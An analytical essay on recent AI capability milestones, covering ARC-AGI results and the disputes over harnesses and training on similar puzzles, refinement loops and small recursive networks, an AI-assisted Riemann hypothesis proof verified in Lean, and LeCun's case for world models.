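The human action count for each level is the median among people who completed it. At launch, the foundation used the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent after the foundation revised its scoring.

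By the revised standard, Astra is well above the human level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features and at its highest effort setting, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level.

Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

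Each version has lasted less time than the one before. More than five years passed between the release of ARC-AGI-1 and o3's score. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90 per cent, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, if OpenAI's memory features count. It is becoming harder to invent short puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. This is good evidence that the gap between people and AI has narrowed in this kind of ability, though companies had more reason to prepare for the later versions than for the first.

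### Reasoning models and refinement loops

Pretraining alone did not produce these results. The foundation reports that even the newest base models, which answer without reasoning at length first, did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page distinguishes base LLMs from reasoning systems for the older puzzles.

A reasoning model writes down a possible rule, applies it to the examples and, if it doesn't fit, tries another. Chollet and colleagues regard this written reasoning as a program in ordinary language. The program can be very long. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, solved it with 138,000.

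Developers can also put a loop like this outside the model. Jeremy Berman's system asks an LLM for many possible solutions written as English instructions, and Eric Pang's asks for Python programs. The loop then works as follows:

1. The LLM proposes several programs that might turn the example inputs into the example outputs.
2. The software tests each program on the examples and records the mistakes.
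3. The LLM receives the best programs and their mistakes, and proposes improved ones.
4. When a program gets every example right, or the budget runs out, the software applies the best one to the test grid.

In the puzzle above, the program "move red three cells right" would pass the first example and fail the second. The recorded mistake would show that red should have ended directly below blue, a strong hint about the real rule. Pang's system also saves useful pieces of program to reuse later. Another system, SOAR, trains the LLM on its own successful and failed searches. This improved results with openly available models on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52 per cent.

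Loops of this kind can be expensive. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, but at 38 times the cost per puzzle. Johan Land's system combined written reasoning with generated programs and used models to choose between candidate answers. It scored 72.9 per cent at about $39 a puzzle. By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent without such a loop. Chollet and colleagues had expected this, predicting that companies would build the best general improvements into their own systems.

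NVARC won the 2025 competition with test-time training, which changes the model's weights instead of a written program. The system trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering. NVARC's model has 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading LLMs have, and its developers had already trained it on many artificial puzzles. It scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle, less than half of Poetiq's score at under a hundredth of the cost. The competition's strict limit on computing explains part of the difference in cost.

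These systems are close to the solver that Chollet sketched in 2019, which would write many candidate programs, test them on the examples and keep the best. He thought researchers would first need to design a programming language containing Core Knowledge, and that doing this was critical to progress towards general AI. He was largely right about search, but LLMs turned out to be very good at proposing candidates, and they made such a language unnecessary because they can write the programs in Python or English.

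Like RL, the loop needs a way to tell which candidates are wrong. In grid puzzles, candidates can be checked against examples with known answers, much as a proof checker can check proofs in mathematics. There is no equivalent check for decisions such as which research question to pursue, so success on the puzzles may not carry over to them.

### Small networks with no language model

A system can solve some of the puzzles without a pretrained language model. In 2025 researchers at the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million weights. Its design, inspired by the brain, connects a network that updates often to one that updates slowly. The researchers reported a score of about 40 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model, it scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent on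 ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation then changed one part of the model at a time to see which mattered, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary network of similar size lowered the score from 39 to about 36 per cent. Training the model to answer in one step, without repeatedly improving its own earlier answer, cut the score to 19 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from this repeated refinement, not from the brain-inspired two-speed design.

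Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the idea further in *Less Is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has a single network with two layers and 7 million weights. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of numbers z that it uses as working notes. Each improvement step is as follows:

1. Update the notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the old notes: z ← f(x, y, z).
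2. Update the answer using the notes: y ← f(y, z).
3. Do both of these three times in a row.
4. During training, compare the answer with the correct one and adjust the weights. Keep y and z as the starting point for the next improvement step.

The function f is the same two-layer network every time. Each improvement step applies it 3 × (6 + 1), or 21, times, and the model takes up to 16 steps, for a maximum of 336 applications. The computation can therefore be as deep as a single pass through a 672-layer network, but the model stores only two layers of weights. Having few weights also makes it harder for the model to memorise its small training set.

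According to Chollet and colleagues, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Although the network is very small, these scores are well above those of base LLMs such as GPT-4o, which were trained on far more text.

But the network handles a new puzzle differently from a person or a reasoning model. Its training data includes the examples from the test puzzles, with a label for each puzzle, but not the answers. The developer multiplies those examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them, and the final answer is chosen by a vote over the network's answers to the altered versions. The network has to train again to handle a new set of puzzles.

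The foundation found that very little of the older Hierarchical Reasoning Model's ability carried over from one puzzle to another. When it trained the model only on examples from the puzzles in the test, the score was still 31 per cent, down from 41.

CompressARC is an extreme version of this approach. It has only 76,000 weights, which start from random values for each puzzle, and it trains on nothing but that puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, counting both the information it needs to store and the corrections needed to reproduce the grids exactly. A short description has to exploit regularities such as symmetry, and those regularities then determine the missing grid. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

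A small network without a language model also won an early trial of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, with a score of 12.58 per cent. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, so it could avoid the others. This was still guided trial and error, however, and the final scoring rules heavily penalise wasted moves.

So these networks refute the claim that solving abstract puzzles requires learning from human text. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that general AI requires large language models, because none has come close to the best LLM scores on ARC-AGI-2, and none can write a letter or follow a spoken request. Most usefully, they show that repeated refinement works with or without language. A future system could combine refinement with knowledge learned from video or from acting in the world, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

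### The dispute over harnesses

How impressive Astra's result is depends partly on whether 62.7 or 99.9 per cent is the right score. At the launch, the foundation refused to use special harnesses for official scores, arguing that the results could reflect their builders' ingenuity instead of the model's ability. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the model still scored 0 on another game.

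The foundation treats this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three it says the harness builders had worked with. If that is right, the harness helped with one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which is a less damning result.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. It reran the model with two settings enabled, one to keep the model's earlier reasoning and one to summarise old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8 per cent. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI titled its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two figures may therefore come from different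 sets of games, which would make OpenAI's claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5 doubtful.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He said harnesses are unacceptable if they are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but general settings that every customer can use are fair if the tester reports them and their cost. From September the foundation published two scores for Astra. One uses the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it writes, and the other uses the model provider's memory features.

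How much of a game a system remembers strongly affects its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features even with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller history of the game. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as many news reports did, because the two models used different harnesses.

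Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. The foundation's description doesn't support this, because the differences it lists are in how the model stores and reuses earlier work. People playing the game also remember what happened earlier, and this isn't considered outside help.

The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. The higher score is the better estimate of what users can get Astra to do. That score is for an LLM with a general-purpose harness, so it supports the broader version of the sufficiency claim.

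### Practice on similar puzzles

Even with a fair harness, another possible explanation is that companies trained their models on many similar puzzles. Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but reasoning models undermined this. A company can have a model invent new grid puzzles and solve them, use software to check the answers, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the kinds in the hidden test.

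The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, it saw the model refer to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the usual colours for these numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model must have learned the colour code during training, so the format was no longer new to it, though this doesn't prove that it memorised any answers.

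ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for because its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. They also tested pairs of games for similarity. If one program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games probably shared too much.

Even so, companies could train on exploration games in general. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 was the first major model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and on Witness it statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the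 genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Nobody seems to have published a similar check on Astra. Its action count shows that it needed little experience within each game, but the count leaves out any experience from training. Under Chollet's formula, a model that had practised on 100,000 similar games should get a much lower intelligence score than one that had seen none, even if both used the same number of moves. The human players also had years of experience with objects and often with video games, so the comparison has never been perfectly equal. But only OpenAI knows what Astra trained on.

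Practice on similar games cannot fully explain Astra's success, because a model that had only memorised solutions would fail in hidden games with new rules. The foundation's replays show Astra writing compact notes on where objects were and which control rotated or extended which part, then using the notes to plan its moves. When it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game and added new parts as it met guards and moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened. The test was meant to measure these abilities, but it remains unclear how far beyond Astra's training they extend.

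### Chollet's view of LLMs since 2024

Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024 that LLMs would not lead to general AI, and that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because excitement over LLMs had drawn money and attention away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* republished the remark in October 2026 and added that no LLM had come close to success on the benchmark. Astra had beaten the human baseline a month earlier, so that claim was already out of date.

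His opinion of the technology has changed a lot. After o3's result in December 2024, he wrote that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. In January 2026, he and his colleagues ranked the invention of long written reasoning alongside that of the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs. They also said that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge.

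They still thought general AI would need new ideas, including a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They argued that current models reason well only where their training data covers the subject and software can check the answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. This overstates human ability, since people also reason much better about familiar things. Still, an adult can usually start a new job with far less preparation than a model needs.

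Whether the 2024 claim failed depends on what Chollet meant by an LLM. If he meant a base model that answers immediately, the evidence supports him, because base models still do badly even on his oldest puzzles. But results on his own test are now strong evidence against him if he meant the whole line of research that began with predicting text, since o3 and Astra are LLMs with further training and reached high scores by reasoning in text or in notation they had invented. The claim that OpenAI delayed general AI by five to ten years is harder to judge, because no one knows what researchers would otherwise have achieved with the same money.

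Some of the foundation's later expectations have also proved wrong. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that matching human efficiency on the grid puzzles would need new fundamental science. By July, according to Alberto, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90 per cent on both sets at negligible cost. The foundation had also expected that AI would still need many more actions than people to win the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

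Gary Marcus, another longstanding critic of LLMs, sees the result partly as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and that Astra appears to build them. But he had expected developers to need a separate symbolic component, and Astra apparently learned to write the symbols itself. He thinks the main unknown is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures in open-ended real-world tasks.

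The foundation also says Astra's score doesn't prove it is general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and a player can finish one in 20 minutes. The foundation is considering testing open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself next. Those tests would depart from the original idea, because an untrained person can solve a grid puzzle in 30 seconds but usually can't invent something on request.

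## The Riemann hypothesis proof: a language model with a proof checker

Mathematical research requires a kind of invention that the ARC puzzles don't test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he found by working with Claude. He wrote the proof as computer code instead of a conventional paper so that a program called Lean could check every step. Claude had help from an expert and from Lean, which is a very different kind of software, so what the proof shows about LLMs depends on how much each contributed.

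### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a precise statement and then a proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and theorems already proved. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : ℕ)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
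    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers. The second assumes that m is twice a (hm) and that n is twice b (hn). The third line is the claim. The last line proves it by replacing m with 2a and n with 2b, then multiplying out the bracket, so that both sides become 2a + 2b. If the claim had ended in "+ 1", the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have reported an error.

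Lean does this in two stages, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program turns shorthand such as "rw" into elementary logical steps, and a small one, the kernel, checks them. If a mistake in the large program produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it. Users can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

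In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent sure it was right. Hales then started a project to verify the proof with a computer proof checker, and the work took from 2003 to 2014.

Lean does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because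 Lean will then accept the proof.

### Why long chains of reasoning should fail

Since 2023 LeCun has argued in talks that LLMs are bound to fail at long tasks because their errors compound. If each step has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that every step is correct is about 90 per cent for 10 steps, about 37 per cent for 100 steps, and 0.004 per cent for 1,000 steps.

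A checker can change this, mostly by catching errors early. If it tests each step immediately and the model can retry, 1,000 steps take about 1,010 attempts on average (1,000/0.99). If it tests only the finished answer, the model needs about 23,000 complete answers on average, or 23 million steps.

Real proofs are harder than this, because a step can be valid and still useless. Lean would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in the middle of an argument about prime numbers. Finding the valid steps that lead towards the goal requires something besides the checker.

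LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are irretrievable and independent, which is often false. Reasoning models can notice many of their mistakes and go back. Errors can also be concentrated in particular problems or steps. If a model gets every step right on 99 out of 100 1,000-step problems and every step wrong on the other, its average error rate per step is 1 per cent, but it solves 99 per cent of the problems. If instead every problem contains ten steps the model can never do, and it always gets the other 990 right, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the model never succeeds, however often it retries. A checker can help the model correct slips, but it doesn't supply the ideas missing from the steps the model can't do.

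METR's measurements also fit the formula badly. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours. A constant error rate would therefore put its 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. On 20-hour tasks, a constant error rate would give 6 per cent success, but METR's curve predicts about 30 per cent. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for the model.

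### AlphaProof and the Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind combined a language model with Lean in AlphaProof, which competed unofficially on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Nature* published the company's paper on it in November 2025. AlphaProof learned as follows:

1. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean. It produced several versions of many of them, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.
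2. A second network, which had first learned to predict code and mathematical text, read the current state of a proof. It suggested next steps and estimated how much work remained.
3. A search program explored the most promising steps as a branching tree, while Lean rejected the invalid ones. DeepMind adapted this method from AlphaZero, which had mastered board games by playing against itself.
4. When the search proved or disproved a statement, reinforcement learning made the successful steps more likely.

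When the language model mistranslated a question, AlphaProof could still practise on the result, because it was a definite statement to prove or disprove. For the hardest contest problems, the system also generated many variations of each one and trained on those before trying the original again.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions also took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

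A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard with LLMs that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Both solved five of the six problems within the pupils' time limit without a proof checker, and human judges marked the answers. This is strong evidence that an LLM can reason correctly through several pages of difficult mathematics without Lean to correct it. Harmonic, a start-up, also reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025, using Lean.

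### The results of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and their setters expect a talented teenager to find them in a few hours. In 2026 AI was applied to questions that nobody had answered. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified the result.

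In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. This version includes a smooth outside force on the fluid. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also posted a 79-page paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, claiming a breakdown with no outside force. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that the argument depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

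OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 papers written by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. Xena counts around 38 papers whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One of them claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily assume it did.

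Authors have retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three out of roughly 400 unchecked papers would be a remarkably low failure rate, but papers that nobody has examined closely may contain other errors.

AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a person needs days or even weeks to translate a one-page textbook proof, even when all the definitions already exist. AI agents at the company Axiom have now translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Anthropic had previously produced a 13-million-line version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These projects formalised mathematics that people had already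 worked out, so they are stronger evidence that AI can translate proofs than that it can discover them.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

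The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate. A zero with real part r adds an error that grows roughly like x^r, so if the hypothesis is true, the error stays close to the square root of x. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes up to 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion.

Earlier, in August 2026, Claude had raised the share of these zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic called this a by-product of an attempt to prove the full hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated checks to 60 copies of itself, while the staff did little more than encourage it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford saw "no pathway" from such approaches to a proof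 of the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, because a few among infinitely many make up 0 per cent.

One of OpenAI's October papers then proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number smaller than 1. This limits the error in the prime estimate less tightly than the Riemann hypothesis does. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called its implications "staggering".

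Alpöge began serious work on the full hypothesis the same day, 6 October. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, his four-page note dates the main breakthrough to 15 November and the proof of a more general result to 16 November, about six weeks after he began. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about equations over finite number systems, where mathematicians already knew that the counterpart of Riemann's hypothesis was true.

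Stepanov's method puts an upper bound on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, as are many of its derivatives. If the first m − 1 derivatives are zero at each solution, each solution counts as m zeros. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted this way, so there are at most d/m solutions. With degree 100 and m = 10, for instance, there are at most 10.

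The method needs derivatives, but you can't differentiate a whole number such as 7. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced differentiation with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how long the series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

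So Alpöge supplied the starting idea and steered Claude towards it. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University described the partnership as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. It is unclear exactly how they divided the work or how much computing power they used, according to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*. The announcement also did not include which version of Claude was involved.

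Few people expected a proof so soon. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might find one by 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### What the checks covered, and what remains

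The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, endorsed the certification.

The communities first confirmed that the theorem was the right one. This was easier than usual because Alpöge had used a statement that others had already added to Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors.

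They then had to consider whether Lean itself might be wrong, since it had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Several checkers written in different programming languages therefore checked the full proof, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Two of them have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false argument, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumption hidden in the code. It would be very surprising if the proof were wrong.

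The code covers a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function that mathematicians include in the hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute can't consider awarding the prize before late 2028.

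Understanding the proof may take longer still. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks it is extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. Alpöge has a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language, but it runs to more than 250,000 pages and he considers it unreadable. A good version could be far shorter. At the Stacks Project's ratio of about 2,090 lines of Lean to a page, his code would correspond to some 8,300 pages, though this comparison is rough because AI-written code may contain a lot of unnecessary detail. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft guide to the methods.

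Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defining a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't produced one. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the achievement is no less impressive as evidence of ability, because before November nobody could show whether the hypothesis was true or false. The unreadable draft still matters, because explaining a result is part of a mathematician's job, and general AI would have to do that too.

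### Was it the language model, the checker or the subject?

Arguably, Claude did the reasoning and Lean only certified it. The gold-level Olympiad results support this, since those LLMs had no checker. So does the quasi-Riemann proof, which people could follow for themselves. Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts (2026) agree in their post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. What is new is clearly the LLM, because Lean has existed since the 2010s without producing anything like this.

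But a proof this long would be nearly worthless without a checker. If Claude had made an error in one line per million, the chance that all 17.4 million lines were correct would have been about one in 35 million. Many such errors would be easy to repair, but somebody would have to find them first. LeCun's argument applies well here, though it fails for a two-page Olympiad solution.

This supports Gary Marcus's long-standing argument that neural networks need to work with symbolic software, which applies exact rules to explicit statements. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. Lean's kernel is about as symbolic as software can be. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" nature of AI models with Lean's "hyper-literal" one. Because of this difference, errors in one are unlikely to match errors in the other.

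AlphaProof fits Marcus's thesis better than the Riemann proof does, because Lean guided AlphaProof's training and every search. Nobody has reported how often Claude used Lean during the six weeks. Only four days passed between the final result and its release, so either much of the formal work was done during the search, or Claude wrote millions of lines in a few days. If the formal work was done during the search, feedback from Lean may have helped Claude avoid wrong turns. Otherwise, Lean mostly confirmed what Claude had already worked out. Giving the same model the same problem and budget with and without Lean would show how much the checker contributes to discovery.

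Even if the proof needed both Claude and Lean, this is a modest hybrid, because Lean's kernel contributed no ideas about prime numbers and Claude wrote the kernel's input. Someone who counts Lean as part of an LLM's harness, like a calculator or a code interpreter, can take the proof as support for the broader sufficiency claim. It gives less support to the view that a pretrained network should be enough by itself.

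In August, Claude worked with almost no direction and did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude succeeded. This suggests that his choice mattered a great deal, although Anthropic may also have improved the model in between. Lean cannot check whether Claude is able to choose a promising line of research, and this is the part of the work where Claude's independence is least certain.

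The proof is not evidence that large language models are the only route to general AI. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a rival draft of about 900 pages that he had written without AI over almost 12 years. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, finds it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't ready for publication, and other mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, a person reached the same result by a completely different approach. That would show that the problem doesn't require anything peculiar to language models, though not that another kind of machine could solve it.

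### From mathematics to other fields

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, is among those who have drawn conclusions about other fields from this proof. The inference has some force, because people regard research mathematics as one of the hardest things a mind can do, and the same family of models also writes software and answers medical questions. If LLMs had been incapable of long, original reasoning, that should have shown up in mathematics.

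The main objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check, so a company can train a model on millions of problems, as with grid puzzles, without waiting for an experiment or paying a human judge. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Deep Blue showed that a machine can excel in an intellectually demanding field without becoming good at much else, although an LLM can already do far more than a chess program.

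A small error rate in the checker makes a large difference. Suppose a model produces one good idea for every 10,000 it proposes. A proof checker rejects all the bad ones, leaving only the good one. A human reviewer who recognises every good idea but wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad ones would also approve about 100 bad ideas. The model could be equally inventive in both cases, but only about 1 per cent of the ideas the reviewer approved would be good. In medicine or economics, identifying the good one might take years.

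Some fields are closer than others to mathematics in how reliably answers can be checked. Engineers already use formal proofs to check chip designs, and tests can catch many errors in software. Experiments in chemistry and biology are slower and noisier, but they still reveal mistakes. A manager deciding whom to hire or a historian judging which cause mattered most has much less to check against.

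For the same reason, the proof barely narrows the measured gap to general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher on that part of their test. Its score for memory storage would stay at zero unless something else had changed.

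## World models: LeCun's proposed replacement for language models

Yann LeCun's main objection to LLMs is that predicting text can't teach a system how the physical world behaves. Objects in that world move continuously and often hide one another. He wants to replace LLMs with systems built around a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence). Its first funding round reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a September 2026 lecture, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun said LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He thinks machines will probably surpass human intelligence one day, but not in the next three years. He also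 said that no leading company dares to depart from LLMs, for fear of falling behind. If he is right, LLMs have no equally strong rival partly because the money went to LLMs, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that no rival could work.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often compares the data that LLMs and children learn from. A large LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 60 terabytes (TB). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes (MB) a second:

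16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

By this count, the child has taken in nearly twice as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that text provides too little knowledge, and that machines should learn mostly by observing the world.

The figure for the optic nerves is very uncertain. In a 2024 version of the argument, LeCun assumed 20 MB a second, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as an LLM of the time. With the newer figure, doubling an LLM's training text would give it more data than the child, but that would not prove that the LLM understood gravity.

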